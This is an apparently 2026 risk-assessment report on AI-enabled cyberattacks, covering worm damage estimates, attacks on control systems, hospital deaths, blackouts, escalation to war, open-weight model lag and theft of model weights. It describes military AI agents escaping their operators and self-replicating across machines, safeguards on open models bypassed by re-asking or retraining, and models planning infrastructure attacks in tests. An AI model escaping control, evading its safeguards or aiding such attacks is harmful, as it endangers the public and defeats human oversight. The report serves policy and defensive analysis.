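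Most of the disagreement is about how willing attackers would be to release a destructive worm. The median expert estimated a 35% chance that at least one of the strongest states would release one in a given year if able to, while Halstead and Righetti estimate 3%. The median superforecaster put the willingness of criminal and terrorist groups at 90%, while Halstead and Righetti put it at 4%.

History mostly supports the lower figures. The strongest states have probably been able to launch such worms since 1998, but NotPetya, which also hit companies in Russia, is the only known case in which one did so to cause destruction. WannaCry's payment addresses received only about $250,000, while North Korea took $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in a targeted theft. A Ukrainian criminal group infected about 10 million computers with the Conficker worm in 2008 but never used them for a major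 attack because the worm had drawn too much attention. These cases are weak evidence, though, of what states would do in a major war or what a terrorist group would do with a capability it has never had.

### What changes if AI can write elite exploits?

In GovAI's hypothetical scenario, a study at the end of 2025 finds that an AI model enables 25% of individual professional hackers to find the flaws and write elite exploits, given three months of full-time work. The model has no safeguards, and anyone can download it.

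In the table, this raises one number from 0.1% to 25%. If nothing else changes, the yearly chance of an attack rises only from 4.2% to 5.8%, because few of these hackers could build the rest of the worm. If AI also builds the rest for them, raising the 8% to 100%, the yearly chance rises to about 25%. At $10 billion per attack, the extra expected damage is about $160 million a year in the first case and $2 billion, more than ten times as much, in the second.

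In their simulations, Halstead and Righetti also re-estimate what AI would do for the other levels, and they vary the damage from $1 billion to $150 billion. Their median estimates of the extra damage fall between roughly $1 billion and $10 billion a year, with wide ranges around them. These estimates cover only the first major worm, which could inspire a copycat or frighten people into patching. The estimates also leave out any benefit of AI to defenders, so they apply better to the months just after a release than to the long run.

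The model may understate the risk because it assumes that everybody at a given level has the same ability, so either all of them can build the worm or none can. Suppose instead that 50 professional hackers are willing, and each independently has a 2% chance of being able to build the whole worm with AI's help. The chance that at least one succeeds is 64% (1 − 0.98^50). The model would multiply the 2% by a near-certainty that somebody is willing, and get about 2%. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that a separate term for the number of attackers might have been better. Adding one could change the answer a great deal, since there are tens of thousands of professional hackers in the world.

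### What the survey found

The Forecasting Research Institute helped run the survey in two waves, both before Claude Mythos. In July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and 8 experts answered. In December 2025 and January 2026, the superforecasters answered again but only 4 experts did, so the "median expert" figures of 38% and 35% above are based on four people's answers. Halstead and Righetti recruited experts who were easy to reach, and some of them had already commented on drafts of the report.

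In the first wave, respondents also directly estimated the chance that at least one worm would do $10 billion or more in damage in 2026. The median expert's estimate rose from roughly 12% to 41% if AI could write elite exploits as in the scenario, and the median superforecaster's rose from roughly 5% to 15%. Several respondents described a dangerous period just after a new capability appears, before defenders catch up.

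No known attack in 2026 has come near that size. This doesn't refute the forecasts, which were for a scenario where anyone could download such a model without safeguards.

Respondents also estimated the total damage from all data-damaging worms in the year. With the new capability, the median expert's estimate rose from about $15 billion to $67 billion, and the median superforecaster's from $10 billion to $33 billion. Halstead and Righetti find the estimates without the capability implausibly high, since past attacks imply about $1 billion a year. Smaller worms are unlikely to account for the gap, because worms spread exponentially and a few huge attacks should therefore cause most of the damage.

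The respondents' views on extreme outcomes explain part of the gap. Both groups gave about a 0.1% chance of $1 trillion to $10 trillion in damage in the year, even without better AI, which alone adds $1 billion to $10 billion to the expected damage. But reaching $1 trillion would take at least seven worms at the $150 billion bound in a single year, so if that bound is right, most of this part of the estimate is unwarranted. People also find it very hard to tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% chance, and using the lower figure would cut this part of the estimate by a factor of ten.

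The estimated increase is probably more reliable than the totals, because a respondent who exaggerates the damage both with and without AI can still get the ratio right. The two direct methods both give a rise of roughly two- to fivefold, but they are not independent, since the same people answered both questions after reading the same 16-page summary of the worm argument.

### Is AI close to that capability?

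In the first wave, the median expert expected AI to reach the scenario's level in 2031 or 2032, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029 or 2030. The report gives both years for each group. Halstead and Righetti say these forecasts now look conservative.

They made that judgment after seeing how quickly exploit writing improved. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to exploit a set of flaws in Firefox, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos produced 181 working exploits for the same flaws. It also wrote an attack on the operating system FreeBSD that worked remotely, needed no click from the user and gained full control of the machine. The attack meets every part of the definition of an elite exploit except reach, because too few machines run FreeBSD.

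Anthropic's specialists obtained these results with very large computing budgets. The scenario involves a moderately skilled hacker working alone for three months, and nobody has published a test of this. Halstead and Righetti don't think AI has reached the level, partly because the public can't use Mythos without its safeguards, but they can't rule out that an openly downloadable copy would reach it.

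Elite exploits may also be getting less rare for other reasons. An AI-assisted search of Google's list of zero-days that attackers had used found about four elite exploits from 2020 to 2024 and five in 2025 alone. States and spyware companies were behind almost all of them, and none came from an ordinary individual hacker. Nobody has independently checked this count.

### Shared software, banks and the cost of responding

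A single faulty software update can cause large losses, even without a worm. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's count. No attacker was involved. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than an hour and a half, but airlines canceled flights and hospitals postponed treatment while staff repaired computers, often one by one. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion.

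That is at least $635 per crashed machine, even though the update destroyed no data and the fix was known within hours. A hostile update that wiped the same machines would presumably cost much more. The attacker would need access to only one supplier, not an elite exploit for each machine. NotPetya entered Ukraine through a supplier in this way.

Banks are a special concern because they share suppliers and depend on one another's payments. If a software failure stops one large bank from sending money, other banks expecting that money may run short of cash the same day. Customers who then lose confidence may withdraw deposits even from banks whose computers work. The International Monetary Fund warned in April 2024 that reliance on shared technology providers exposes the financial industry to system-wide shocks. It cited a 2023 ransomware attack on one provider that caused outages at 60 US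 credit unions at once.

Lloyd's calculated the indirect losses in the Bashe scenarios from data on how much industries trade with each other. That method can account for losses at a factory waiting for parts, but it would probably miss those from a panic among depositors. The $150 billion bound is therefore a poor guide to the damage from an attack that sets off a banking crisis, and there is no comparable record of past attacks to estimate that damage from.

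Defenders also spend heavily when an attack is only likely. The blog post *Cyber Superstorms* lists 15 flaws so serious that organizations across many industries had to drop other work for weeks. They occurred between 2014 and 2025, about 1.25 a year, and the post estimates that responding to each one cost $1 billion to $10 billion. The PHP flaws of October 2026 would probably qualify, though attackers are known to have used them against only a few machines.

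The cost estimate is based on Log4Shell, a flaw discovered in 2021 in a logging tool that an estimated 93% of companies' cloud systems contained. One US government department spent 33,000 hours responding to it. In a survey of security workers, 27% said their organization had become less secure because the response took people away from other defenses. The post argues that two such events close together could therefore cost more than twice as much as one.

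| Scenario in the post | Events per year | Cost of responding per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2025 average | About 1.25 | $1 billion–$12 billion |
| AI is useful but defenders offset much of it | 2–3 | $2 billion–$30 billion |
| AI regularly outpaces patching | 4–6 | $4 billion–$60 billion |
| Open models match Mythos within months | 8–12 | $8 billion–$120 billion |

The post presents these figures as rough estimates. The upper ends are probably too high, because Log4Shell was an unusually widespread flaw and most of the other 14 events must have cost less. The three AI scenarios rest on assumed frequencies, with no data to support them. Still, the post includes a cost that the worm model omits. Even without a worm, several emergencies a year could cost as much as the $1 billion to $10 billion that Halstead and Righetti expect from worms, and such emergencies are much more likely than a worm.

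### Are cyber catastrophe losses exaggerated?

Johansmeyer argues that the economic danger from cyber catastrophes is smaller than many people claim. For each attack on his list, he used the highest published loss he could find, partly to show that the risk looks modest even by those estimates. He also warns that many of the figures come from news sites and company blogs that don't explain their methods.

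Halstead and Righetti found more reason to doubt the early figures. The list gives losses of $65 billion for SoBig, a 2003 email worm, but estimates presented to the US Congress that year ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. Melissa, a 1999 worm, cost more than $1 billion according to one source, while its author's plea agreement put the damage at more than $80 million. Many of the largest numbers come from Mi2g, a security firm that kept its method secret and had a commercial interest in alarming people.

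Mi2g's data imply that yearly damage from major attacks grew 46-fold between 1999 and 2003, but losses in a survey of US organizations by the FBI and the Computer Security Institute grew only 1.6-fold. If Mi2g's 1999 figure and the survey's growth rate are both right, the damage in 2003 was about $4 billion instead of Mi2g's $120 billion.

Johansmeyer's skepticism about the size of past losses seems justified, and inflated figures are a poor basis for predicting what AI will do. But past losses were modest partly because of luck, so future losses could be larger. One researcher stopped WannaCry by registering a web address. Maersk nearly lost all its data to NotPetya, and recovered only because a power cut in Ghana had taken one backup machine offline before the worm could reach it.

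The record is also too short to rule out rare disasters. If a $100 billion attack had a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance of seeing none in the 17 years from 2009 to 2025 would be 84% (0.99^17).

Halstead and Righetti allow for much of the exaggeration by basing their estimates on WannaCry and NotPetya and ignoring the early loss figures. If a typical worm costs half as much as they think, the expected damage halves, but AI could still multiply the number of attacks. Johansmeyer's list supports that concern, because many of its worms date from the few years when a single person could write one.

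## Could AI-enabled cyberattacks cause mass deaths or war?

WannaCry and NotPetya cost billions of dollars, but they mostly destroyed data. To kill many people, a cyberattack would have to stop something that keeps them alive, such as a power grid or a hospital, or push a government into war. Attacks on hospitals have already killed people, probably dozens in the United States over six years. A week-long blackout across a large region could kill thousands, though no attacker has come close to causing one. Only a major war could reach the top of the damage scale, and the argument that hacking would start one relies on hypothetical scenarios.

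### What an attack on a physical system needs

Suppose an attacker has used a software flaw to take over a programmable logic controller (PLC), one of the small computers that open valves and run pumps in a water plant. The attacker wants to poison the town by raising the dose of a treatment chemical. They need to know which part of the controller's memory sets the dose, and whether the pump can deliver a dangerous amount. They also have to silence the alarm and act when the staff won't notice for hours, because an operator who notices can switch the pump to manual control and end the attack in minutes.

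The attack therefore requires knowledge of the plant, access to its control equipment, good timing, and damage that operators can't quickly reverse. The creators of the Stuxnet worm managed all of this. The control network at Iran's enrichment plant had no internet connection, so the worm traveled on USB drives. It did nothing harmful until it found a Siemens controller attached to the particular motor drives that Iran's centrifuges used. It then ran the centrifuges too fast for about 15 minutes, waited almost four weeks, and slowed them nearly to a stop for 50 minutes, while the operators saw normal readings. Outside analysts estimate that it broke about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Iran replaced them within months, and no one is known to have died.

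The attacks on Ukraine's grid were simpler. On December 23, 2015, Russian hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three electricity distributors. They had broken in at least six months earlier through infected email attachments, and had spent the time stealing passwords and studying the control software. They didn't need a flaw in the control equipment, because they could log in as operators and open the circuit breakers. To slow the recovery, they also wiped computers, disabled the devices that linked substations to the control rooms, and flooded a call center with calls. But the breakers still worked, so engineers closed them by hand at the substations and restored power within about six hours.

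A year later the same group cut off about a fifth of Kyiv's electricity for a little over an hour, using malware that sent commands in the grid's own protocols. The malware also tried to disable protective relays, which disconnect equipment before it burns out. The industrial security company Dragos concluded that the attackers had hoped to damage equipment when engineers restored power, and that a coding mistake prevented it. Such damage would be much more serious than an open breaker, which engineers can close in minutes, because a utility may wait a year or more for a new large transformer.

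### Which steps does AI speed up?

Better bug-finding adds little to many attacks on American utilities, because the attackers haven't needed to find a software flaw. Hammer, in *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, reviews the official record and finds that they got in through shared passwords, factory defaults and remote logins left on. In November 2023, hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at a water station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, whose factory password was reportedly 1111. The operators ran the station by hand. In January 2024, attackers guessed a password in Muleshoe, Texas, and made a storage tank overflow for 30 to 45 minutes.

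AI helps attackers understand unfamiliar equipment. In July 2025, experts at a roundtable broadly agreed that attackers' use of AI had been incremental so far (Federation of American Scientists, *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk*, 2026). But a year later, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026) reported that attackers were using AI to write scripts against the family of industrial controllers that Stuxnet attacked. The scripts use a public software library to read and change a controller's memory, and they look like ordinary monitoring tools. The agencies say that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time this takes. Attackers might once have had to obtain the device itself or study its manuals, a security specialist told Sabin (*AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, 2026).

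These attackers relied on known flaws and weak passwords, and the agencies judged that they were probably still exploring and preparing. Other attackers caused disruption that summer, hitting more than 30 water systems in Minnesota on July 26 and 27, according to The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026). One town's plant went offline, and another town kept its system running by hand. Ynetnews' *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days in unprecedented cyberattack* reports that the water attacks reached 12 states and caused flooding and drops in water pressure, and that some towns told residents to boil their water. Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026) reports that the British plant was so small that its loss had no noticeable effect on the country's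 supply. US officials privately blamed Iran for the water attacks, but it is unclear how much AI contributed to them.

A separate campaign, which US agencies link to Iran, is more worrying than an attack that stops a pump. The Hacker News reports that the attackers changed the data on operators' screens and disabled alarm and shutdown logic. Stuxnet also hid its effects from operators. Disabling shutdown logic removes a safeguard meant to keep a fault from becoming a fatal accident.

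AI models can also plan such attacks, at least against simulated targets. The security firm Frenos tested ten models on simulated water and power systems. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, the three best commercial models produced a workable plan 89.5% to 92.9% of the time. The best foreign open-weight model did so 36.2% of the time, and the best American open-weight model 5.2%. But Frenos supplied the information about the targets, and the models sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access they didn't have. In a real attack on a Mexican water utility in January, hackers used Claude to find the monitoring interfaces but failed to get into the controls.

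There is much less evidence that AI helps with lasting damage. Stuxnet's creators could test their code on real centrifuges, and the failed relay attack in Kyiv shows what can go wrong without a good test. A model can't look up a plant's undocumented wiring or learn from a manual how a 30-year-old pump will fail. It might learn some of this by monitoring the plant's network for months, as the hackers in Ukraine did, and an AI agent could monitor hundreds of plants at once. Nobody has publicly documented such an operation.

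### How many people have cyberattacks killed?

Individual deaths are hard to attribute to cyberattacks. In 2020 a woman died after her ambulance had to bypass a hacked hospital in Düsseldorf, but German prosecutors concluded that she would probably have died anyway. Better evidence comes from comparing large numbers of patients.

*Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) matched a database of ransomware attacks with records from Medicare, the public insurance program that mainly covers Americans over 65. The database covers 2016 to 2021 and includes 74 attacks that affected 163 hospitals. The study compared these hospitals with others that were attacked at least five weeks later. Every hospital in the comparison was therefore attacked eventually, and the exact timing of an attack is close to random.

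The researchers found that the in-hospital death rate rose by 34 to 38% among patients who were already in the hospital when the attack began. Because these patients were admitted before the attack, the result doesn't depend on which new patients went elsewhere. The number of patients the hospitals treated fell by 17 to 24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks.

SecureWorld (2024) reports an estimate, made before the study was published, that the attacks killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients over the six years. During an attack, about four in every 100 hospitalized Medicare patients died, compared with about three normally. The estimate covers only Medicare patients, so the true toll is probably higher.

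Together, the hospital attacks of those six years therefore killed about as many Medicare patients as California's law requires for a single catastrophic incident. At the same rate, an attacker would have to hit roughly 120 to 190 hospitals at once to kill 50 such patients. Fewer might be enough, because patients would have nowhere else to go. In an earlier version of the study, McGlave and colleagues found that nearby hospitals took in most of the displaced patients, and found no rise in deaths there. But during a month-long attack on four hospitals in 2021, two neighboring emergency departments had more patients and longer waits, according to the American Hospital Association (2023).

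Evidence from the 2017 WannaCry attack, the largest test so far, is mildly reassuring. The attack disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, and Ghafur and colleagues (2019) found no measurable rise in deaths, though they called deaths a crude measure of harm to patients. AI seems more likely to increase the number of hospital attacks than the deaths per attack. Ten times as many attacks would mean about 70 to 110 deaths a year among Medicare patients.

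### What would a long blackout do?

GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that a grid attack would have to leave about 100 million people without power for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in damage. That is roughly 10,000 times more disruption than any grid cyberattack has caused so far. As a rough check, such a blackout would total 16.8 billion person-hours, about 12,000 times as large as the outage from the 2015 attack in Ukraine, which totaled at most 1.35 million customer-hours.

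GovAI examined whether attackers could cause such a blackout by damaging critical equipment, or by setting off a cascading failure and keeping the grid from recovering. It found that attackers would be limited mainly by their capacity to coordinate many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets, not by any single hard technical step. The United States has more than 7,000 power plants on three separate grids, according to CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*.

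Coordination mostly takes skilled labor. AI agents may soon supply that labor cheaply, so this obstacle could shrink quickly. But GovAI argues that an AI system that could give less skilled attackers that much capacity would probably pose more serious risks in other fields. GovAI considers $10 billion attacks qualitatively easier to carry out and a more useful warning threshold.

Lloyd's published a more expensive scenario in 2015. According to Insurance Journal, hackers in the scenario damage generators and black out 15 states and Washington, D.C., leaving 93 million people without power. Fortune (2015) reports that the blackout lasts about four days and costs $243 billion, or $1 trillion if the hackers disable twice as many generators. The smaller loss is about $650 per person per day, compared with about $140 in GovAI's estimate. The two estimates of daily cost per person therefore differ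 by a factor of almost five, even though both assume that the attack happens.

Lloyd's also expected deaths. The August 2003 blackout, which had nothing to do with hacking, gives a rough idea of how many. It lasted about a day in New York City, and Anderson and Bell (2012) estimated that it caused about 90 extra deaths among the city's 8 million people. At the same daily rate, a week-long blackout affecting 100 million people would cause about 8,000 deaths. The rate could rise as hospitals ran out of generator fuel, or fall as people found somewhere with power. A blackout of this size would probably meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths.

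Estimates of much larger death tolls assume a much longer outage. Peter Pry, who worked for a congressional commission on electromagnetic attacks, warned that a year-long nationwide blackout could kill up to 90% of Americans. To cause such a blackout by hacking, an attacker would have to stop engineers from restoring the grid for months, and no cyberattack has stopped them for even a week.

### From an intrusion to a war

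Spying on a computer and sabotaging it require much the same access. If a government finds foreign malware in the network that warns it of missile launches, it can't easily tell whether the intruder wants to collect information or to disable the network before an attack. *Escalation through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) notes that some warning satellites and communications systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces. A country that interferes with them to gain an edge in a conventional war could seem to be preparing a nuclear strike. Its rival might then put its nuclear weapons on alert, or use them while it still could.

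AI could make such mistakes more likely by increasing the number of intrusions and making it harder to know who is behind them. In February 1998, as the United States prepared for possible air strikes on Iraq, hackers broke into US military computers and officials suspected Iraq. The hackers turned out to be two teenagers in California and a young Israeli. Investigators today can often assume that a very sophisticated attack came from a state, but they could no longer assume this if AI gave thousands of people the same skills.

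Leaders may also have less time to respond and depend more on machines for information. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) warns that AI could shorten response times. Chris Inglis, a former US national cyber director, worries about AI both carrying out attacks and detecting them. In Axios' *The Big One* (2026), he describes the danger that a machine's report could give a person the confidence to push the "Big Red Button."

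There is no publicly known case of a hacker bringing a country close to a nuclear launch, but ordinary computer errors have caused false alarms. In 1979 a training program at the US air defense command made it look as if the Soviet Union had launched a large attack. Officers checked the warning against radar and satellite data and found no sign of one. A hacker would have to corrupt several independent systems to defeat that kind of check, but in a crisis leaders might act before the check was finished. Estimates of this risk depend on judgments about how people behave under extreme pressure, and there is almost no data to test those judgments.

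### Would military AI agents change this?

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue that autonomous cyberweapons are a credible path to catastrophe even without superintelligent AI. They divide a cyberattack into seven stages, from scouting the target to achieving the goal, and cite AI tools that can already do most of the work at every stage but the last. In that stage the agent must decide for itself what to do on a messy real network, which they call the weakest link. They regard the rest as mainly a matter of getting the tools to work together.

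They expect states to use such agents to target rivals' electricity, fuel and water supplies, because threatening these gives a state leverage. A small country might also want an agent that retaliates automatically if its leaders are dead or cut off. Competition would push states to deploy agents before testing them fully. If a state lost control of one, the agent could copy itself across the world and run in pieces on many machines, and defenders would have to find every piece.

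Dubber and Lazar answer several objections:

- To the objection that AI agents are too fragile, they reply that network traffic follows clear protocols and is easier to interpret than a battlefield. WannaCry and NotPetya did billions of dollars in damage with no ability to adapt.
- To the objection that defenders would notice such large models moving around, they reply that thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from companies without timely detection.
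- To the suggestion of an international ban, they reply that countries couldn't verify one and that code leaks easily.

They concede that running a model in scattered pieces would be slow and harder to hide, and guess that the technology is a few years behind current capability.

Their case for autonomy has become stronger since 2025, because AISI has seen AI models complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system and take over a hardened company network. Their case for catastrophe is weaker. They take their definition of catastrophe from Richard Posner, who puts the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed about 230,000 people, at the lower end of the scale. But their worked example ends with an election commission losing its voter records, and they don't estimate how many people a rogue agent would kill.

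The comparison with WannaCry and NotPetya is also weaker than the argument requires, because those worms spread among nearly identical Windows computers, while power and water plants differ from one another. Some physical equipment is standardized, however. In October 2026 hackers took over internet-connected refrigeration controllers in hundreds of French supermarkets and heated some units to 122°F. Food spoiled and some stores reported fires, according to Tom's Guide's *AI researcher warns cyberattacks could take down power, banking and water*, which found no confirmed use of AI.

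Persistence is probably the strongest part of the argument. Estimates based on past outages assume that the attacker doesn't come back. Ukraine's engineers restored power in six hours, but an AI agent that attacked again every night for a month could keep cutting it off. Such a campaign would come closer to causing the sustained blackout in GovAI's analysis than any past attack has.

### How much does past restraint prove?

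States that could cause serious damage through cyberattacks have mostly chosen not to. Chinese hackers spent at least five years inside American infrastructure networks, apparently preparing for a future crisis, without disrupting them. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off air strikes and the United States attacked Iranian computers instead. Kreps and Schneider (2019) found in survey experiments that Americans were less willing to retaliate with force for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects. So far, cyber operations seem to have given governments a way to respond without starting a war.

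Cyberattacks have also had limited effects during wars, when fear of escalation should matter less. Russian hackers caused another Ukrainian power outage in October 2022, but Russia's missiles did far more damage to the grid. The attacks of July 2026, if Iran was behind them, came months after American and Israeli air strikes had begun, and their known effects were still modest. Iran may have held back or been unable to do more.

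This record is good evidence about deliberate attacks by states, but weaker evidence about an agent that has escaped its operators, because such an agent wouldn't fear retaliation. It would still need to understand a plant and do damage that engineers couldn't quickly repair. AI could also make states less restrained if it made attackers harder to identify, because a government that expects to stay anonymous has less reason to fear retaliation.

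### How far up the damage scale could each route reach?

The levels in the table assume that the attack succeeds, and they say nothing about how likely that is.

| Route | Worst recorded harm | Level it could plausibly reach | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware in hospitals | 42–67 Medicare deaths over six years | California's threshold, if attackers hit more than 100 hospitals at once | Measured deaths, extrapolated |
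| Attacks on water systems | Flooding, low pressure and boil-water notices | California's threshold, if safety systems fail at a large plant | Small incidents and scenarios |
| Regional blackout | 225,000 customers for up to six hours | OpenAI's "severe harm" | Cost models and deaths in other blackouts |
| Escaped military AI agent | None known | "Severe harm", if it could sustain a blackout | Scenarios alone |
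| War after a misread intrusion | None known | Global catastrophe | Scenarios alone |

The only route discussed here that could clearly lead to a global catastrophe is a government misreading a cyber intrusion and starting a nuclear war, which could kill far more than ten million people. Better bug-finding has the least direct effect on this route, because the harm would come from the government's decision to launch.

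## How do strong cyber capabilities spread, and what does their spread put at risk?

How much harm AI-assisted hacking can do depends partly on who has the best models. Even if a developer keeps a model to itself, other companies may build models that are nearly as good and publish the weights, or thieves may copy the developer's weights. So far, open-weight models have been roughly four to seven months behind the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own service. Withholding a model therefore gives defenders a few months to prepare, but they could lose that time if the weights are stolen.

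### How far behind are open-weight models?

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported in July 2026 that two leading Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

The short end of AISI's headline range comes from 70 narrow tasks, such as exploiting a single flaw, with five attempts at each. On these, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on a company, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and never among the best hacking models, so V4-Pro's lag on long attacks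 exceeds AISI's range.

Other estimates fall in or near the same range. For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag at four months in May 2026. It put the gap at 8 points on Epoch's Capabilities Index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But at the index's usual pace of 14 points a year, 8 points would take almost seven months. The two figures can differ because the best score rises in jumps, so the lag looks short just after a jump.

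Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index of hacking tests to assess Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology put the same model only about four months behind, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

These figures may be too low or too high. *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, perhaps because developers can tune their models to these tests. It also warns that outside hosting companies may run open models badly, which would make the gap look larger than it is. AISI used such hosts and thinks its setup slightly underestimated the open models.

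### What a few months are worth

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. On August 14, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of extra testing because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Even with that delay, the weights came out less than five months after the Mythos announcement.

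In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, though the gap between them depends on the test. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has reason to stress the danger of open models, but the US government also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. By then, the best closed models had improved further. The Straits Times reports that in tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks, while GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test.

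In the months before August, defenders found thousands of serious flaws through Project Glasswing. Fixing them took longer, and Halstead and Righetti expect defenders to start benefiting from a new model only after 6 to 12 months. If an open model of similar skill arrives after 5 months, attackers can get it before defenders start to benefit.

Withholding a model also can't permanently keep its capabilities from attackers if others keep publishing open models that are a few months behind. AISI estimates that the length of hacking task a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lag of 4 to 7 months means that open models can complete tasks about 36% to 55% as long as closed models can, and the tasks open models can complete keep getting longer. Once the weights are public, the developer can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model.

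It is unclear whether the lag will keep shrinking. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practice in controlled environments. A company whose models are behind in general ability can use such training to try to catch up in hacking first. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is consistent with this. It found that the older GLM-5.2 was similar to a model from December 2025 in general ability, but similar to one from February 2026 in hacking.

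Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, may have limits as a way to copy cyber capabilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason that Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, lags behind. This may be because closed models refuse most requests for exploits, which leaves an imitator little to learn from. Even so, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts.

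### What open models have changed so far

There is strong evidence that open models will help attackers if asked. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. V4-Pro sometimes refused, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's own protected models. A user who has the weights can also retrain a model to stop refusing.

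Open models are also cheap to run. One full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, but repeated attempts won't help if the model can't do one of the necessary steps at all.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects the main effect to be on organized crime. Criminals could use their own hardware to manage teams of hacking agents through a whole break-in, with no AI company watching. Saxe argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, so a tool that helps with many tasks could change it a great deal.

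Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before the updated browser reaches users, so for a time even careful users have no update to install. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) had GLM-5.3 study such fixes, and the model wrote working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. These exploits need a click, so an attacker still has to get people to visit a malicious site, and they fall short of the elite exploits that could drive a large worm.

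Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, argues that people have exaggerated the danger. In the fall of 2026, he argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April. He thought a release would have led to more break-ins, but as an acceleration of existing trouble rather than a sudden change. More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. By October 30, after PHP2Shell and other serious disclosures, he still largely held this view, but he was nervous and doubted that "fine" was the right word.

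The record so far is short and incomplete, but it is closer to Lambert's view than to predictions of chaos. The October disclosures don't settle the question, because the researchers who found PHP2Shell used closed models.

### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets its capabilities immediately, even if the developer has decided not to release the model. RAND's 2024 report on protecting weights defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each of the attacker levels OC1 to OC5. A developer at a given security level can probably stop attackers at the matching level and below. For each security level, the last column of the table adds up Halstead and Righetti's rough counts of the attackers above that level.

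| Security level | Strongest attackers it should stop | Actors who might still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | About 10,000–100,000 |
| SL2 | Individual professional hackers | About 100–1,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | 15–55 |
| SL4 | Leading cyber powers in their standard operations | About 5 |
| SL5 | The strongest states in their top-priority operations | None, if the defenses work |

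No leading developer appears to have said publicly which security level it met in 2026, as *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI on protecting data centers and model weights, also notes. Probably none has reached SL5. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets out requirements for that level, is still in its first revision and claims only that such a system "could plausibly thwart" the strongest states. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national program to reach SL5, covering hardware, software, staff and buildings.

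Better vulnerability discovery could lower a developer's security level without any change in its own systems. If AI gives criminal syndicates a ready supply of zero-days, a developer at SL3 may no longer be able to stop them, and the number of possible thieves rises from a few dozen to hundreds. This inference may overstate the change, because a syndicate with excellent exploits still lacks a state's spies and its ability to tamper with equipment. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, lists 38 distinct ways to attack, only some of which use software flaws.

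AISI's Zero Energy test is the closest public evidence on the theft of model weights, because the simulated company, like an AI developer, has sensitive research to protect. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per run to take over the research systems. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned, according to Help Net Security, that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team. The models also had to obtain only a short password hash, whereas someone stealing model weights would have to get a huge file out.

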